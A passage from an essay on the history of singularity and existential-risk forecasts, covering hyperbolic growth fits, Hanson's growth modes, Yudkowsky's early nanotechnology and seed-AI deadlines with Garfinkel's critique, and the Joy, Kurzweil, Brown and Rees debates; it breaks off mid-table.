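Forty years after von Foerster, two geophysicists at the University of California, Los Angeles, repeated the exercise with population, world output and stock-market indices. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, started from a logistic equation and let the ceiling rise with the population, because more people develop more ways to feed themselves. If the ceiling rises faster than the population, the brake disappears and the equation becomes

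dp/dt = r·p¹⁺ᵟ.

This has the same form as the equation for self-improving machines, and it also reaches infinity at a finite date for any δ above zero.

Finding that date was difficult. Johansen and Sornette found that the population data looked reasonable with end dates of 2030, 2040 or 2050. Simple fits with the date left free gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P. When they added oscillations that speed up as the end approaches, they got 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economic data. The extra terms helped narrow the range, but a curve with more adjustable terms also fits noise more easily.

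They took the infinity in their equation to mean that human society would change its behaviour, not that the population would become infinite. In physics, an infinity in an equation often marks such a change in a system, as when water freezes. They knew that population growth had peaked in 1970, about eighty years before their date. Because eighty years is only 4% of the two thousand they had studied, they interpreted the slowdown as the smoothing of an abrupt change and suggested that the transition had already begun.

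It is a reasonable way to read the mathematics, but it leaves the date with little meaning. If growth can peak eighty years early without counting against the theory, it is hard to say what should happen in 2052. Their simple population fit has already failed as a forecast. With their published constants, it gives about 12 billion people in 2026, nearly 50% more than the actual population.

### Jumps instead of one curve

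Hanson agreed that growth had accelerated but thought it had done so in jumps. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modeled estimates of world output over the last two million years as three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. Once industry has fully taken over, output doubles every 6.3 years. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and about 140 times faster at the second.

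A third jump of the same size would cut the economy's doubling time to between one and two and a half weeks. To estimate when it might come, Hanson looked at how much the economy grew in each mode. Output had grown by a factor of a few hundred under hunting, and again under farming, before the next mode began. Growth under industry would reach a similar factor in the twenty-first century, so he thought a new mode might appear within the next hundred years. He called this a weak suggestion, and it rested on only two transitions.

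Hanson's model gives less warning than the hyperbola does. On a hyperbola, the growth rate rises steadily for decades before the end, so a long slowdown is evidence against it. In Hanson's model, a new growth mode starts small within the old economy, and output can grow at the usual pace until shortly before the jump. The slow growth since 1970 is therefore only weak evidence against his model, though the lack of early signs also makes the model harder to test.

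Neither side has good data for the distant past. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates of population and output before about 1500 are largely guesswork. Growth fits a hyperbola only if it accelerated gradually over those thousands of years. If it didn't, the record may contain little more than one dramatic speed-up, around the industrial revolution, which isn't enough to establish a law.

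### Testing the economy for signs of acceleration

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize in 2018, looked for evidence in recent statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he asked under what conditions rapid progress in computing would speed up the whole economy.

One condition for growth to accelerate is that people spend a larger share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper. An industry adds to overall growth roughly in proportion to its share of spending. If computing makes up 5% of spending and its productivity grows by 20% a year, it adds one percentage point to annual growth. If its share falls, as food's did, that contribution shrinks however fast chips improve, and overall growth depends mainly on slower industries such as health care and education.

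The other condition is that computers can replace workers easily enough. Companies then use more and more computers, and the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital climbs towards 100%. Output grows with the number of machines, which has no natural limit, unlike the number of workers. If production still needs people at some stage, the number of workers limits output.

Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Spending hadn't shifted decisively towards information goods, and productivity growth hadn't accelerated. Capital's share of income was rising, as the second condition requires, but so slowly that the threshold was about a century away. His data end before the recent boom in AI. They are good evidence that the cheaper computers of 1960 to 2015 didn't cause explosive growth, but weaker evidence about the effects of machines that can replace a much wider range of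 workers.

David Roodman, then an adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy, revived the hyperbola in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and included random shocks, so it gives a range of futures. In the median future, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign of instability that might end in explosion or collapse, not as a literal forecast. He noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted.

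World output growth slowed from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% a year since 2010. Von Foerster, Johansen and Sornette, and Roodman all extended curves on which growth should have kept rising during those fifty years.

Roodman thought AI was the most likely way for the old pattern to return, and the economics supports him on this point. The feedback loop ended when extra output stopped producing extra people. If machines could do research, extra output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas. The history of population can't show whether or when engineers will build such machines, so a date drawn from these curves assumes that they will. At 3% a year, world output takes about 23 years to double, and the annual figures up to 2025 show no sign of a faster growth mode.

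## Why did the Singularity Institute aim for 2010?

The Singularity Institute had one of the shortest timelines of the period. Its co-founder Yudkowsky feared that someone would soon destroy humanity with molecular nanotechnology, and he believed that only a superhuman AI could prevent this. He therefore based the timeline on an estimate of when nanotechnology weapons would arrive, rather than on a growth curve, and planned to build the AI first.

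Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of objects atom by atom. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could arrange atoms in almost any way and copy themselves. Drexler calculated that if each one took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one assembler would become 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. If such machines escaped and could feed on living matter, they might consume everything alive, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Yudkowsky took this kind of accident seriously, but he thought it much more likely that armies would use nanotechnology on purpose.

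### A 30% chance of survival

In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the other Extropians in January that he expected the first uses of nanotechnology to be entirely destructive. Researchers at places like Zyvex, a Texas start-up that hoped to build an assembler, would naively publish what they knew, and someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo. Nanotechnology could also supply a computer powerful enough for a seed AI, but the program would need months of debugging, and he didn't think humanity would have that long. The main hope was a "quick kill" in AI before then. He expected it all to be over, one way or the other, by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

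Two months later, Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving, "probably less". *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Den Otter, 1999) quotes his estimates in order to disagree with them. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to become superhuman, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. His most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006, but his earliest date for the war was 2003. On both the realistic and the earliest dates, the war would come before the AI, and people would survive only if they could change that order.

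The date of 2020 assumed that Yudkowsky wasn't involved. When someone on the list asked where it came from, he answered in *Re: Singularity?* (1999) that AI researchers would need that long to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". He would have liked to finish by 2005.

Den Otter, unlike Yudkowsky, thought a superhuman mind was more dangerous than nanotechnology. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", while a superhuman mind would have everyone at its mercy. He suggested moving to Mars and delaying the Singularity until he could become superhuman himself. In the same thread, Yudkowsky (1999) dismissed the Mars colony as impractical. He argued that a superhuman AI might turn out to be kind, but grey goo would certainly spare no one. He also thought upgrading a human would take far more advanced nanotechnology than destroying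 the world would, and he didn't expect such upgrades before 2025. If superhuman minds were hostile, only the first person to become one would benefit, and everyone else would have a reason to sabotage the attempt. He concluded that people should build a superhuman AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

Another member, Billy Brown (1999), was much more optimistic. He thought people had a very good chance of coping with these technologies even without an early AI, because the changes would come gradually enough, and he saw little danger in superhuman AI. He still agreed with Yudkowsky that progress should go faster, but for a reason that didn't require believing in the race, since more people would die the longer it took to reach practical immortality.

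### The case for building AI first

By June 2001 Yudkowsky was working on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would reliably benefit humans and not harm them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) argued that AI is the only one of these technologies that can have a conscience, and that a Friendly AI employed in nanotechnology would work eagerly on defences and refuse to design weapons. Yudkowsky also thought AI was safer in itself, but said his case for developing it first didn't depend on this. He argued that AI should come first because success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI.

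Some simple algebra shows how much this argument can support. Let *a* be the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone when it arrives. Let *n* be the chance that, if nobody hurries, nanotechnology arrives first and kills everyone. Suppose that a friendly AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology completely, while surviving nanotechnology would do nothing to make AI safer. The chance of survival is then

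1 − *a* if AI comes first, and

(1 − *n*)(1 − *a*) if nobody hurries.

In a passage from the 1999 thread that Brown quotes, Yudkowsky called the behaviour of a superhuman AI "a fifty-fifty coinflip". If *a* is 50% and *n* is 90%, the chance of survival is 50% if AI comes first and 5% otherwise. This matches his claim in the same passage that the coin flip offered ten times as much hope as all other happy outcomes together. AI first is better whenever *n* is above zero and AI isn't certain to kill everyone, which is why Yudkowsky could be so relaxed about the odds of hostility.

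But people who hurry have less time to make the AI safe. If hurrying raises the chance of disaster from *a* to *r*, it is worthwhile only when

1 − *r* > (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*).

If *a* is 50% and *n* is 90%, hurrying is worthwhile even if it raises the danger from AI to almost 95%, but if *n* is 1%, the danger must stay below 50.5%. The case for haste therefore depends almost entirely on a high *n*, which requires nanotechnology to be both close and nearly impossible to survive.

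Bostrom made the argument more carefully in *Existential Risks* (2002). He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden human extinction and a badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most likely. He still wanted superintelligence early, because he thought it would speed up nanotechnology research so much that little time would pass between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. Getting nanotechnology first, he argued, would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence, which people would have to face at some point anyway. That last point is true, but how well prepared people are when they face those risks matters a great deal. In 2000, Joy had wanted people not to build the self-copying machines at all.

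### 2010 as a deadline

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) estimated when each technology in the race would arrive, assuming that progress continued at its current pace and that no other revolutionary technology came first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, at 2040. For nanotechnology, he started with Drexler's prediction of 2015, published in *Wired* in 1995, and adjusted it for later news. He gave nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving by 2012, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a 95% chance between 2002 and 2020. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier.

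If these dates were right, AI would arrive ten years too late. Yudkowsky thought it could catch up because AI research is relatively easy to invest in and speed up, while uploading was too far behind to be worth considering. He therefore set a target of 2010, though he said 2005 would be preferable. He considered 2010 the probable deadline for AI to arrive before more destructive technologies, but "not the most likely date" for a superhuman AI.

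His probabilities show why he would have preferred 2005. If the remaining probability is split evenly between early and late dates, nanotechnology had about a one in six chance of arriving before 2007. The chance that it would arrive before an AI finished in 2010 was more than one in three, and about one in two after he moved the midpoint.

The argument also depended on nanotechnology being nearly impossible to survive, and Yudkowsky had less support for this claim. He thought nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and that weapons made with nanotechnology would lack them. He expected powerful organisations to develop these weapons as fast as they could, then use them for blackmail or attack. But he admitted he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos in any detail. He couldn't find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do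 at each stage, or how long the software would take to write. He therefore had no detailed scenario to support the most important number in the argument.

To meet the deadline, Yudkowsky wanted AI to grow as quickly as the Web had. He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, and he didn't think two full-time programmers were likely to bring about the Singularity. Under his plan, volunteers would develop a free AI architecture called Aicore and a programming language called Flare. Companies would use these tools to write and debug software more cheaply, and an industry would form around them. The industry's improvements would eventually make a seed AI possible, and the planned Institute would pay to run it on rented supercomputers. He estimated the Institute would need about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years.

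He also planned for losing the race. The Institute might pay for advance designs of space stations where some people could survive a nanotechnological war, or it might design a crude seed AI that could run as soon as nanotechnology produced fast enough computers. If the mere prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, he wanted the basic knowledge of AI stored somewhere like Australia, so that the survivors could do better in the next race.

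### From deadline to forecast

In *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a futurist sees possibilities while a "Singularitarian", someone working to bring the Singularity about, sees goals. He still treated 2010 as a goal when he announced the plan on New Year's Day 2000. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) called 2010 "the target date", assuming that work began soon.

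Ten months later, in October 2000, the Institute forecast almost the same year. In an introduction to the Singularity on its website, its best guess was that its final AI would become superhuman "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It said this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. In January 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he had moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. When Jim Fehlinger (2001) asked him about this in *What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date.

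| Written | Superhuman AI | Nanotechnology | Kind of AI date |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999, quoted by den Otter | 2020; at best 2006 | War before 2015; at the earliest 2003 | Forecast |
| September 1999, Yudkowsky | 2020 without his help; 2005 with it | None given | Forecast and hope |
| January 2000, Yudkowsky | 2010, preferably 2005 | Even chance by 2010 or earlier | Deadline |
| October 2000, Singularity Institute | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | None given | Forecast, dependent on funding |
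| January 2001, Yudkowsky | 2008, perhaps as late as 2020 | None given | Forecast and planning date |

Yudkowsky explained the change in a note he added to the plan after the Institute opened in July 2000. He wrote that much of the plan was obsolete, and that he now thought he understood seed AI well enough that a private team might develop one with fewer resources and without volunteers or a new industry. Less than a year earlier he had thought that no single project could build a mind, but he now expected his own small project to do it.

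The new forecast suspiciously matched the old deadline, even though the deadline depended on how fast other people were developing nanotechnology and the forecast should have depended on how hard AI is. This may have been chance, or it may have happened because a team with a deadline tends to plan for meeting it. If the Institute had estimated the difficulty of AI without the deadline in mind, it could just as easily have arrived at 2030 or 2060. A critic on the list made a similar point that October in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*. He accepted that an explosion of intelligence was becoming possible, but thought it foolish to insist on a date, since it might happen by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow. He added that AI researchers had often embarrassed themselves with confident dates, and that outsiders had come to regard the whole field as a joke.

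### Why 2008?

Fehlinger remembered that Yudkowsky's date had originally been 2035, then 2025 and now 2008. In his reply, Yudkowsky gave four reasons for the change.

Yudkowsky used to imagine the Singularity as a distant celebration at which everyone would link their computers to run the first seed AI. *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) tells a hopeful story like this, in which the Institute tests its AI in July 2007, on a day when people donate all the world's spare computing power. By 2001, he said, he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.

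In the same thread, Samantha Atkins (2001) asked where the design, the development plans and the funding were. Yudkowsky replied, in a message that Atkins quoted the next day, that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down, raised the money or hired the engineers, all of which took time. Hibbert (2001) thought Atkins was being too harsh, since Yudkowsky had only explained why he changed his own estimate and wasn't trying to convince anyone else. That is a fair defence of the post, but the Institute was also giving about the same date to potential donors, who needed better evidence than one person's unwritten design.

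Yudkowsky (2002) published some of the design in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which divided a mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The Institute never turned this theory into a working seed AI. In a later call for programmers, Yudkowsky wrote that he had replaced it with a deeper theory, which a few brilliant people might be able to implement. Neither theory had an obvious influence on the systems that eventually transformed AI.

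Yudkowsky's second reason was that a brain wastes most of its computing power because its parts are slow. He assumed neurons take about 200 steps a second, so a brain that has to react quickly can't take thousands of steps one after another and must use enormous numbers of neurons at once. He thought a fast computer could do much of the same work in sequence with far fewer operations, so he cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

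For some tasks, a fast machine does need fewer operations than a slow one working in parallel. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a machine with slow parts could check every name at once, making a million comparisons in one step. A fast machine can start in the middle and repeatedly discard half the list, which takes about 20 comparisons. But it saves no operations when every part of the input must be processed, as when the retina detects edges across a whole scene.

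The size of the saving also depends on which estimate you start from. Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second already allows for most of it, because he asked how many instructions an ordinary computer needs to do the retina's work. Bostrom's upper bound of 10¹⁷ counts signals between neurons and doesn't allow for it. Dividing that by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, which is close to Moravec's figure. Yudkowsky put a chip in March 2001 at about a billion operations a second, so a computer of that size would have needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips. You could get down to between ten and a hundred only by applying Yudkowsky's discount to Moravec's figure. Another contributor to the thread, nde_plume (2001), preferred Moravec's estimate without a discount, and thought that anyone willing to buy enough computers could already match a brain.

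A 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction equals ten to thirteen doublings. At one doubling every eighteen months, sufficient hardware would arrive 15 to 20 years sooner. Yudkowsky had moved his date by 17 years, so this reason could account for the whole change if his earlier date had depended on hardware.

Language models later gave Yudkowsky's estimate some support. Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, performs about 16 billion operations for each fragment of a word it writes. A machine with 10¹¹ operations a second, equivalent to a hundred chips from 2001, could in principle run it faster than most people talk. The model is far from human-level, but it can do much more than most researchers in 2001 would have expected from so little computing power. However, training it took about 7 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken the same machine more than 200,000 years. Yudkowsky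 had expected programmers to write most of what the model learned from data.

Nanotechnology had moved much faster than Yudkowsky expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI had also sped up, though less. The progress in nanotechnology was a good reason to want AI sooner, but it did little to show that AI would arrive sooner. Nanotechnology could have sped up AI by providing much faster computers, but he had just said that a cluster of ordinary computers would be enough.

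Yudkowsky said he used to ask himself how ludicrous it was to think he would ever collect a cent of Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked how soon he would have to do something to get it done before the Singularity. The new question leads to an earlier date even if the person's beliefs stay the same. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a flood by June and a 50% chance by December might say they expect it in December, but they would try to finish the flood wall by June. So part of the move from 2025 to 2008 may have come from the new question rather than a changed forecast, and readers who heard only the year couldn't tell how much.

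### Was nanotechnology about to arrive?

Yudkowsky could point to some real experiments. He remembered when nanotechnology was "a loony dream" and people still argued over whether a machine could form chemical bonds by pushing atoms together. In 1989 IBM researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a needle ending in a single atom, to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell used the same kind of microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom.

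*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes at length an essay from the same period in which Yudkowsky also made an argument about proteins. He observed that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into the corresponding protein, and lacked only the information. He thought that 100 kilobytes from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that gave people nanotechnology overnight. A graph of the smallest things engineers could make reached the size of atoms in about 2035, but he thought the new microscopes had made it obsolete. His guess for nanotechnology was "no later than 2010".

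The experiments showed that people could place single atoms, but an assembler would have to place huge numbers of them quickly. The IBM letters took about 22 hours. At that rate, building an assembler of a billion atoms would take about 72,000 years. The argument about proteins shows that the missing step is small when measured in kilobytes, but not how long people will take to find it. Someone could have argued in 1900 that a few pages of text from the future would provide penicillin, without knowing when people would discover it.

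Chemists also disagreed about whether assemblers were possible. Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared the 1996 Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, raised two objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. The first, which he called the problem of fat fingers, was that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and there wouldn't be room for them because the fingers would also be made of atoms. The second, the problem of sticky fingers, was that an atom bonded to a finger strongly enough to be moved might not detach in the right place.

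Drexler and several colleagues replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. In his designs, an arm would hold a reactive molecule at its tip and press it against the right spot, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes, which build the proteins in every living cell, already put molecules together according to instructions without controlling every atom separately. In 2003 Drexler and Smalley continued the dispute in open letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published that December. Smalley argued that machines like ribosomes need water and can make only the kinds of materials living things make, which excludes steel and silicon chips. Drexler answered that his assemblers would work without water and use mechanical arms and conveyors instead of drifting molecules. Smalley accused him of frightening children with a monster that could never exist.

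Kurzweil sided with Drexler and pointed out that some enzymes work without water. Smalley's original objections apply to a machine that picks up bare atoms with tweezers, so they don't refute Drexler's design. But Drexler hadn't shown that his design would work. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build complicated things, including the parts of more ribosomes, but not that rigid machines could build almost anything. In 2003 nobody had an experiment that could settle the question.

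Expert reviews were cautious about the dates. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing systems might become, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Drexler also changed the emphasis of his warnings. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful nanofactories wouldn't need to contain anything able to copy itself in the wild. They therefore thought an accidental outbreak of grey goo was unlikely, but still considered deliberate misuse a serious danger.

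More than twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler. A successor to Zyvex sells a machine that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, which helps researchers make experimental electronic devices. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester built a molecular machine that joins three amino acids in a set order, but it took hours to form bonds that a ribosome forms in a fraction of a second. The field has advanced fastest by designing proteins. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for this work, and his laboratory now relies heavily on AI. AI has come before nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky wanted, but mainly because nanotechnology was much further away than he believed.

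### Garfinkel's criticism

In 2022 Yudkowsky was predicting that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel used the old forecasts to argue that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of any other clever person who had thought about the problem for a long time. He listed six examples and considered two of them clear failures: the prediction of near-term extinction from nanotechnology, and the belief that a small team had a good chance of building superhuman AI by about 2010. The others were more debatable, including Yudkowsky's view in a 2008 debate with Hanson, when Yudkowsky still expected a few programmers with modest computers to set off a sudden leap in AI.

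Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a full survey would surely make a better impression. He also acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. He still considered the forecast informative because the pattern was so similar. In both cases, Yudkowsky had thought about the subject for years and was unusually confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

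One defender compared bringing up the prediction to digging up somebody's school essays. The defender added that the Institute had called its date only a guess, and that predicting superhuman AI by 2020 hadn't been absurd in 2000. On his personal website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Another reader replied to the defender that a failed prediction stays on people's record even though they can disown an opinion. The disavowal also doesn't cover Yudkowsky's work in about 2005, when, according to Garfinkel, he was still recruiting programmers for a small team to build a seed AI.

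Yudkowsky had already discussed the forecast in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he attributed it to "a certain teenaged futurist". He disliked it when people used a mistake from their own youth to argue that nobody else could do better. He also wrote that almost nobody put probability distributions on such things in 1999, and that being plainly wrong had helped him notice his error. A vaguer forecast based on the same bad reasoning would have been harder to disprove. His point about probabilities is only partly right, because he published a distribution for nanotechnology himself less than a year after the 1999 forecast. He gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, but it did not arrive in that period.

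Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel's conclusion more than to his examples. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that anyone who opens up a new subject will make some bad predictions, and that people with cleaner records often have them because they never made a bold claim. He suggested discounting Yudkowsky's confidence but still giving a lot of weight to his general view of the problem. Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker can still have unreliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 99%. The old forecasts support Garfinkel's point more than they undermine Ngo's. They show that Yudkowsky could be confident and badly wrong about a date, but his later argument that superhuman AI would be hard to control doesn't depend on when it arrives or on nanotechnology arriving first.

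## Why did Joy and Rees expect disaster from the same technologies?

Yudkowsky wanted to escape the danger of nanotechnology by building a superhuman AI first. Bill Joy, who had read many of the same books, thought people should not build some of these machines at all. Joy had worked on the Berkeley version of Unix and helped found Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and came away with part of an unpublished book about people merging with robots. The passage that troubled him most turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but he couldn't dismiss the argument that people might come to depend on machines so completely that switching them off would be suicide.

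### Weapons that copy themselves

Joy gave two reasons for thinking genetics, nanotechnology and robotics more dangerous than nuclear weapons. First, their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many", and so can an engineered virus. Second, small groups could use them. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes, but Joy thought "knowledge alone" would be enough for the new technologies. Companies were also developing them for profit, so governments couldn't keep them in secret laboratories.

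A technology that copies itself can do great damage from a single release, and if it is easy to obtain, many people could cause that release. Both reasons for expecting disaster apply best to genetics, since natural viruses copy themselves and have killed millions. They apply less well to nanotechnology and robotics, because building the first assembler or the first intelligent robot would take a great deal of equipment as well as knowledge. Access would become easy only after somebody had succeeded.

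Joy based his dates partly on expected advances in computer hardware. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits in about 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, had become practical. He now expected manufacturers to be building machines by 2030 that were a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which meant that power would double every eighteen months. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He also thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020.

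Joy admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine in his own work, because software was so fragile. He concluded that engineers overestimate their abilities and would probably build dangerous machines badly. But fragile software is also a reason to doubt that they would build such machines by 2030, as Lanier argued later that year.

Joy took his estimates of the chance of extinction from the philosopher John Leslie, who put it at 30% or more, and from Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy didn't mention that Leslie's figure covered the next five centuries. If the risk were spread evenly over that time, it would be about 7% per century.

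In a note, Joy added that Leslie's estimate would be much higher for anyone who accepted the doomsday argument of the physicist Brandon Carter. For example, someone might believe that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and give the smaller total, in which humanity ends early, a 1% chance. If they regard their own place in the order of births as random, they are a thousand times more likely to be among the first 200 billion people if the smaller total is correct. Their 1% estimate then rises to 91%. Leslie acknowledged that the argument can only revise an existing estimate. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their own births as random draws.

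### Giving up research

Joy doubted that leaving the Earth would solve the problem, because most people would stay behind and the emigrants might take the danger with them. Drexler had suggested defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the living world, but Joy feared that they could attack it. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He accepted that this would require inspections of private companies, some loss of privacy, and scientists brave enough to report their colleagues.

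Joy's model was biological weapons, which the United States had given up unilaterally and a 1972 treaty had banned. It was a poor model, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992. Joy wanted a system of checks like the one for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale. However, the treaty has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have provided for inspections.

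Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the danger. In *Promise + Peril* (2000), he wrote that he often defended Joy against people who thought such scenarios impossible. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He thought self-copying nanomachines were at least one decade away and probably more than two.

But Kurzweil thought that abandoning a whole field would deprive sick people of treatments and ruin any country that tried it. He also thought it wouldn't work, because engineers in many industries were making things smaller for many different purposes, and a ban would drive the research underground, where terrorists might be the only people with the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers could agree never to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.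 Or each machine could depend on a secure central computer for its copying instructions, so it couldn't multiply without permission. He acknowledged that no such control is possible for a living virus, which carries its own instructions.

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Joy's favourite precedent, the treaty banning biological weapons, is fine-grained in Kurzweil's sense because it leaves the rest of biology alone. Kurzweil wrote that any disagreement was about how narrowly to define what people should give up.

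He took some comfort from computer viruses, which had once seemed capable of destroying the networks they spread through. Programmers had developed defences, and he estimated the damage at far below a tenth of 1% of the benefit from computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and answered that people would respond much more intensely to a deadly threat. But he didn't account for the time a response takes. A company can send out a software fix within hours, whereas more than a million people had died of COVID-19 before the first vaccination campaigns began, even though scientists developed those vaccines faster than any before them.

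### The forces that Joy left out

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid thought the danger was more distant. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) compared Joy's essay with the forecasts of the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a small nuclear power plant in every home. Those forecasters had looked only at the technology. Protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours then slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". The same thing was happening to genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable a year earlier. Consumers were boycotting them, and the seed company Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

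Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 … a million", meaning that futurists treat the remaining steps as trivial once someone has taken the first. Joy, for example, had gone from peptides that copy themselves in a test tube to a species of robots. Brown and Duguid said that nobody had explained in any detail how to get from computer simulations of nanomachines to working ones, and they expected useful machines to be decades away. They were right about that. They were also confident that computers would long lack common sense because computers couldn't learn in any significant way, but this part of their reply now looks wrong.

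Their social argument works well for technologies that need customers and permits. A power company has to persuade the people living near its reactor, and a seed company has to sell its seeds. Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs neither buyers nor public approval. Police, laboratory managers and suppliers can still stop that person, but they have to find out in time. The comparison with nuclear power therefore doesn't refute Joy's claim about small groups, though his expectation that whole industries would race ahead unchecked looks much weaker.

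### Even odds for civilisation

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, centred his argument on individuals. In *Our Final Century* he wrote that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that present civilisation would survive to 2100, a sentence quoted in *End of the world?*, the review in Issues in Science and Technology. His publishers made this sound worse by applying the odds to humanity rather than civilisation. The British edition had the subtitle "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", and the publisher's description of the American edition, quoted on the page for Rees (2003), *Our final hour*, gives humanity a 50% chance of survival.

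Rees discussed many dangers, including nuclear war, engineered viruses, runaway nanomachines, superintelligent computers and environmental damage. He also discussed asteroids and volcanic eruptions, but thought them too rare to matter much within a century. He considered physics experiments that might destroy the Earth, which he thought exceedingly unlikely. He thought the nuclear danger had receded but not disappeared. In the Vision interview *Our Fragile Future*, he said that political changes over a hundred years could lead to another standoff as serious as the Cold War.

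Rees's fifty-fifty figure was his overall judgement. He didn't calculate it by adding up separate probabilities for these dangers or by fitting a curve. He based it mainly on the destructive power that he expected biology and computing to give individuals, which only governments had possessed before. He imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button", where a single irrational act or mistake could cause disaster.

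A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters so much. If each of N people has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose p is one in ten million, so that almost everyone who has the power never uses it.

| People with the power | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
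|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
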